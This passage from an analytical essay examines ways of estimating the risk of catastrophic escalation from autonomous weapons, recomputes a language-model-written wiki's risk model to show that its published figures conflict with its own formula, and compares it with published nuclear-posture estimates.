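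Another objection is that a probability alone doesn't show how a catastrophe would happen. Yasir Atalan of CSIS has criticised figures for human extinction on these grounds. In the workshops, participants' answers implied, on average, a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out nuclear war would follow the route they each considered most likely. But as a group they named between five and eight different routes for each crisis, so a median of their answers would describe a war that few of them had in mind.

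The main reply is that governments already act on such judgements. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50% chance Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. Avoiding numbers can be worse. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the American military chiefs estimated a 30% chance of success but told Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean good odds. In a 2018 survey, readers interpreted "a real possibility" as anything from 20% to 80%.

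Asking for the probability of each step also answers part of the complaint about mechanisms, because it shows where people disagree, and it can also show where they agree. In all three Carnegie Endowment workshops, the answers implied a 40% to 45% chance that, if the adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, it would do so before 100 more people had died. The organisers could therefore conclude that preventing early alerts deserves more attention without agreeing on the chance of nuclear war.

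These replies justify using probabilities to locate disagreements and compare measures, but not treating a total such as 5.25% as a measurement.

### Choosing without weights

A government can also look for an option that does tolerably well in every scenario. Under one rule, minimax regret, it calculates how much greater each option's loss is than that of the best option in the same scenario. This difference is the option's regret, and the government picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, loss includes both the risk of war and military disadvantage.

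| Option | Loss if rivals hold back | Loss if rivals race | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive-only | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Supervised strikes with strict limits | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Unsupervised strikes | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Supervised strikes come out best under this rule. A government that instead minimised its worst possible loss would choose unsupervised strikes, whose worst loss is 5, compared with 6 and 9 for the other options. Neither rule uses probabilities, but both depend on which scenarios are listed. Adding a far-fetched scenario with a huge loss can determine the result, so someone still has to judge which scenarios are likely enough to include.

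Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed, relies less on any single rule. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for the conditions under which it fails. The table allows a simple version of this test. If *q* is the chance that rivals race, the expected losses are 1 + 8*q* for defensive-only, 2 + 4*q* for supervised strikes and 5 − *q* for unsupervised strikes. The defensive-only option is best when *q* is below 25%, supervised strikes are best between 25% and 60%, and unsupervised strikes are best above 60%. Advisers who disagree about whether the chance of a race is 30% or 50% would still recommend the same doctrine, provided they accept the losses in the table.

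## Checking a published risk estimate

Longterm Wiki's *Autonomous Weapons Escalation Model* puts the annual risk of catastrophic escalation at 0.5% for a defensive-only doctrine, 4.2% for supervised autonomy, 6.8% for competitive deployment and 14.8% for unilateral breakout. The model's formula and inputs are public, so anyone can recompute these results. Doing so gives far higher risks than the published ones.

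### Who produced the figures

Ozzie Gooen, who founded the forecasting-tools nonprofit Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, runs the wiki. He treats it as something between an official project and a personal one. Language models write all of it, mainly through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. A basic entry costs a few dollars and a more careful one perhaps $10 to $30. Gooen calls the site experimental and warns that any percentage without a citation may well be Claude's guess. He also suggests that readers question the wiki through their own language model, but readers who do so may see a percentage without seeing the warning.

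None of the probabilities that drive this model has a citation. The entry gives references for some historical examples, but not for the chance of a misreading, the number of incidents a year or the weight of each scenario. Its data page lists no sources and has a to-do list of four unfinished sections, including the quantitative analysis and the limitations. The page also shows a rating of 6.5 for rigour, but the site produces such ratings itself, so the score is not an outside review.

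The entry also reports a survey in which 31% of military experts, 67% of AI safety experts and 45% of policy experts thought a flash war possible by 2030. It doesn't give the survey's name, date or number of respondents. Until someone identifies the survey, an analyst should leave these percentages out.

Some of the history is wrong or overstated too. The entry describes the trading halts in the 2010 flash crash as manual, but the pause that stopped the fall in Chicago was automatic. It also calls the use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020 the first documented autonomous lethal engagement. The UN panel that originally reported on the drones said such weapons had hunted retreating fighters, but did not establish that any of them had killed anyone or was operating autonomously at the time.

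The entry was last edited on 27 December 2025, according to a copy from February 2026. The site aims to update it every 90 days, so a reader should compare the inputs below with the current version.

### Recomputing the annual risks

The model multiplies four conditional probabilities, much like the event tree described earlier, and offers three values for each.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
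| Misreading of an incident | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Armed response | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Reply | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Spiral of escalation | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Risk per incident | 6.3% | 19.5% | 45.4% |

The multiplication is correct. Longterm Wiki then uses the low product for the defensive-only doctrine, the middle one for both supervised autonomy and competitive deployment, and the high one for breakout. It converts the risk per incident, *p*, to an annual risk with the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *N* is the number of incidents a year. For the defensive-only doctrine, with ten incidents a year, the formula gives 1 − 0.937^10, or 47.8%, which is about a hundred times the published figure.

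| Doctrine | Incidents a year | Risk per incident | Published annual risk | Annual risk from the formula | Lowest possible annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive-only | 10 | 6.3% | 0.5% | 48% | 6.3% |
| Supervised autonomy | 25 | 19.5% | 4.2% | 99.6% | 19.5% |
| Competitive deployment | 40 | 19.5% | 6.8% | 99.98% | 19.5% |
| Unilateral breakout | 50 | 45.4% | 14.8% | Nearly 100% | 45.4% |

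According to the entry, its annual figures assume independent incidents, and "correlation adjustments" suggest 1% to 5% a year for competitive deployment. No correlation can produce that range, because if incidents with a 19.5% risk happen every year, the annual risk must be at least 19.5%, as the earlier proof showed. All four published risks are below the limit in the last column.

The mistake must lie between the per-incident and annual columns, because the published ten-year risks roughly follow from the annual ones. An annual risk of 4.2% compounds to 35% over ten years, which matches the published figure. Annual risks of 6.8% and 14.8% compound to 51% and 80%, close to the published 52% and 78%. However, the entry's summary puts the ten-year risk of competitive deployment at 10% to 40%, which fits the range of 1% to 5% a year but not the 6.8% in the table.

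It is also unclear what outcome these percentages refer to. The entry mentions 100,000 to more than 10 million casualties, a word that normally includes the wounded, and sets no minimum number of deaths. By Clauset's scaling for past wars, only about one in 11 wars that kill at least 100,000 combatants would kill at least 10 million. Two readers who accept the 5% figure could therefore differ elevenfold on the danger if one takes it as the chance of at least 100,000 deaths and the other as the chance of at least 10 million.

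### Two readings that would rescue the figures

The most charitable explanation is that a step is missing. The formula may give the chance of a flash war, while the published annual figures give the chance that one occurs and becomes a catastrophe. If so, the implied probability that a flash war becomes a catastrophe is similar for all four doctrines, between 0.7% and 0.9%.

| Doctrine | Chance that a flash war becomes a catastrophe | Implied flash wars a year |
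|---|---|---|
| Defensive-only | 0.80% | 0.6 |
| Supervised autonomy | 0.88% | 4.9 |
| Competitive deployment | 0.90% | 7.8 |
| Unilateral breakout | 0.71% | 23 |

This makes the arithmetic work, but it predicts a flash war about every nineteen months even if all the weapons are defensive, and nearly five a year under supervised autonomy. Automated naval defences have been in service for about 46 years, so at the defensive-only rate there should have been about 29 flash wars. Public records show none. If that rate were correct, the chance of seeing none would be about one in ten trillion.

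The model would give only a 5% chance of 46 years without a flash war even if there had been one incident a year instead of ten. The real number could have been far below ten if, as a defender of the model might argue, rivals seldom had automated weapons within range of each other during those years.

The assumed probability of a reply also looks high. One of the four drone shootdowns discussed earlier led to an armed reply. If replies followed 80% of the time, the chance of at most one reply in four cases would be less than 3%. But people made those decisions, and weapons with standing orders to return fire might well reply more often.

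The entry's figure of 10 to 50 incidents a year applies "during crises", so another possible reading is that most years have no crisis and carry no risk. The published figures would then follow if crisis years occurred 1% of the time under the defensive-only doctrine, 4.2% under supervised autonomy, 6.8% under competitive deployment and 14.8% under breakout. This reading doesn't imply a long run of flash wars that never happened, and it is harder to refute by pointing to the lack of such wars on record.

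On that reading, however, the model would show little about autonomous weapons. Outside the defensive-only doctrine, escalation is almost certain once a crisis year begins, so the annual risk is almost equal to the frequency of crisis years. The entry contains no estimate of that frequency and no explanation of why it should be fourteen or fifteen times as high under breakout as under a defensive-only doctrine. Readers also cannot tell which of the two readings, if either, the numbers are based on.

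### Supervision and speed in the model

In the entry's flowchart, people try to override the weapon. They succeed 10% to 40% of the time and are too slow 60% to 90% of the time. The formula has no separate step for overrides, but its range for an armed response is also 60% to 90%, so it probably counts every misreading as leading to fire unless a person stops it. The flowchart's midpoints support this, since they give 26% per incident without an override and the published 19.5% with a 25% chance of a successful one.

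Supervised autonomy and competitive deployment use the same middle values, so a human supervisor stops a quarter of mistaken attacks under both. Their risk estimates, 4.2% and 6.8%, differ only because the model uses 25 incidents a year for one and 40 for the other. Elsewhere the entry estimates that meaningful human control would reduce risk by 40% to 60%, but none of the difference between these two doctrines' estimates comes from supervision.

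The entry's advice on defensive doctrines has a similar conflict. It gives an expected risk reduction of 25% to 40% for limits of this kind, whereas moving from 6.8% to 0.5% would be a 93% cut. Partial adoption might explain the difference, but then the entry would have to specify how much adoption is assumed.

Longterm Wiki attributes the danger mainly to speed. It compares a human decision cycle of 5 to 30 minutes with a machine cycle of 0.2 to 0.7 seconds and calls the machine about 10,000 times faster. The midpoints of these ranges give a ratio of about 2,300. The smallest possible ratio is about 430 (300 seconds divided by 0.7), and the largest is 9,000 (1,800 divided by 0.2), which is still below the published figure.

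Correcting the ratio would not change any of the risk figures, because speed does not appear in the formula. A bigger problem is that the machine cycle allows at most half a second for the weapon to engage. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 25 metres in that time. The claim that people could never intervene may hold for a gun defending a ship at the last moment, but not for weapons that need minutes to reach their targets.

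### Combining the scenario weights

The entry also gives a forecast of how likely each scenario is by 2030 and a range for the annual risk. Its scenario names differ slightly from the doctrine names. For example, "supervised competition" means competition with nominal human oversight, which partly solves the problem that supervision and competition can occur together.

| Scenario | Weight | Annual risk | Midpoint | Weight × midpoint |
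|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive restraint | 20% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| Supervised competition | 40% | 1–3% | 2% | 0.80% |
| Full autonomy race | 30% | 3–7% | 5% | 1.50% |
| Breakout dynamics | 10% | 8–15% | 11.5% | 1.15% |
| Total | 100% | | | 3.5% |

The entry's weights and ranges therefore imply a total risk of about 3.5% a year. The total is 2.1% if every scenario is at the bottom of its range and 4.9% if every scenario is at the top. Breakout has a weight of only 10%, for which the entry gives no reason, but it contributes a third of the total. If the other weights are rescaled proportionally, halving breakout's weight lowers the total to 3.1% and doubling it raises the total to 4.4%.

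If whichever scenario comes about lasts for ten years, the risk over the decade is about 27%. This is the average of the ten-year risks calculated separately for each scenario. Compounding the average annual risk of 3.5% gives 30%, which is too high in this case because much of the risk falls in breakout decades. Those decades could contain more than one catastrophe, but a decade with two counts only once.

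Applying the same weights to the annual risks in the doctrine table (0.5%, 4.2%, 6.8% and 14.8%) gives a different total, 5.3% a year. The 4.2% for supervised autonomy is also above the entry's range of 1% to 3% for supervised competition. None of these totals deserves much confidence, since they all rely on figures with no known basis. They are useful mainly for finding which inputs affect the forecast most.

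### What remains useful

The list of steps and the annual formula are sound. An analyst could keep both, add a step from a flash war to a catastrophe with a stated number of deaths, and replace every input. The analyst would also need to define what counts as an incident, since a 50% chance of misreading is plausible only for serious encounters.

The order of the doctrines is partly defensible, but the model provides no evidence for it, because the inputs never fall from one doctrine to the next and so the results had to rise. Defensive-only systems usually operate in a small area and have a long record without starting a war, which gives some support for ranking them lowest. Ranking a race between automated forces above supervised deployment by one state is also reasonable, since automation on both sides multiplies the risk.

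But the setting also matters. In the earlier invented example, moving the same automatic defence from a remote base to a crowded strait raised the annual risk of war about ninefold, compared with a thirtyfold difference between the model's safest and most dangerous doctrines.

Breakout's place at the top has the weakest support. The model gives it the most incidents and the highest probability at every step, as if it were a more reckless version of an ordinary race, but the formula leaves out the three dangers specific to breakout: preventive attack, loss of control and misuse. The true risk could therefore be higher or lower than 14.8%. The earlier example with invented probabilities for those dangers happened to come to 11.5%, the midpoint of the wiki's range, but that match is not evidence for either figure.

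### A checklist, and other estimates by doctrine

These questions would have exposed most of the problems above, and they apply to any estimate of this kind:

1. Who chose the numbers, when, and has the estimate changed since?
2. What outcome does the probability refer to, with how many deaths and over what period?
3. Can a reader trace each important input to data or to a named person's judgement?
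4. Do the published inputs give the published results?
5. If incidents happen every year, is the annual risk at least as high as the risk from one incident?
6. How many misreadings, exchanges or wars do the inputs imply for past years, and did they happen?
7. Which inputs differ between the doctrines, and why?
8. Which dangers does the calculation leave out, and could a doctrine make them worse?

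Few other estimates are available to test. Baum and colleagues give no probability, and a 2016 RAND report found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method even for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

Barrett and colleagues come closest to comparing doctrines, although they compare nuclear postures instead of ways to deploy autonomous weapons. They estimate how the annual probability of a mistaken American or Russian launch would change if submarines stayed far from the other country's coast, or if missiles spent half their time at a lower level of alert.

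| Posture | Median, if leaders might launch at any time | Median, if leaders might launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move them away | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| One country lowers its alert level half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries lower it half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

This estimate does much better on the checklist. It defines the outcome, explains the main inputs and reports a wide range. Barrett and colleagues generally round to one significant digit to avoid false precision, and offer the complete model to anyone who asks.

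A rough calculation by hand also comes close to the published estimate for calm periods, which account for roughly one percentage point of the published mean. NORAD's six confirmed alarms in seven years are about 0.86 a year, or 1.7 a year for two countries with similar systems, which makes about 63 over 37 years. If none of these had reached the leaders, the rule (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *k* is the number of alarms that reached them and *n* is the total, would give the next alarm a 1 in 65 chance of doing so. Multiplying 1.7 by 1/65 and by a one-in-three chance of launch gives about 0.9% a year. Counting the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995 as one that reached the leaders would double the result, so the estimate depends heavily on how an analyst treats one event.

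Question 7 points to a limitation of the alert figures. The model assumes that a false alarm cannot cause a launch while a country is at lowered alert. If both countries spend half their time at lowered alert, the risk has to fall by about half, so the result mostly follows from the assumption. The submarine figures are more informative because they depend on how long officers need to resolve an alarm and how much extra time the move would give them.

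On question 8, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2020), where the three researchers worked, says that both measures need further analysis before anyone recommends them, because they could affect the risk of deliberate nuclear war. The alert proposal also requires that neither side can tell when the other has stood down, since an enemy that could tell might see a good moment to attack.

In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, makes a simpler comparison between a world with autonomous weapons and one without them. He cites estimates of 0.5% to 20% for the chance of nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades, and expects such a war to kill one to seven billion people in its first year. If autonomous weapons raised that chance by a tenth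 of its value, expected deaths would rise by roughly 500,000 to 150 million.

The arithmetic is correct. A tenth of 0.5%, multiplied by one billion, is 500,000, and a tenth of 20%, multiplied by seven billion, is 140 million. But Aguirre assumes the increase of a tenth for the sake of argument and does not derive it from incidents or experiments. He distinguishes several classes of weapon and considers automated ship defences uncontroversial, yet he uses the same increase for all of them, so a government can't use the estimate to choose between doctrines.

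His argument does not depend on that exact increase. Suppose that replacing soldiers with machines would save 50,000 lives in a war, and that a nuclear war would kill one billion people. The expected deaths would outweigh the saving if the machines raised the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.005 percentage points (50,000 divided by one billion). Hardly any method could detect so small a change. But states may retaliate less often for lost drones than for lost crews, as in Lin-Greenberg's wargames. If this lowered the chance of nuclear war by 0.005 points, the machines would save another 50,000 lives in expectation. The comparison therefore depends on whether autonomous weapons raise or lower the risk, and Aguirre assumes that they raise it.
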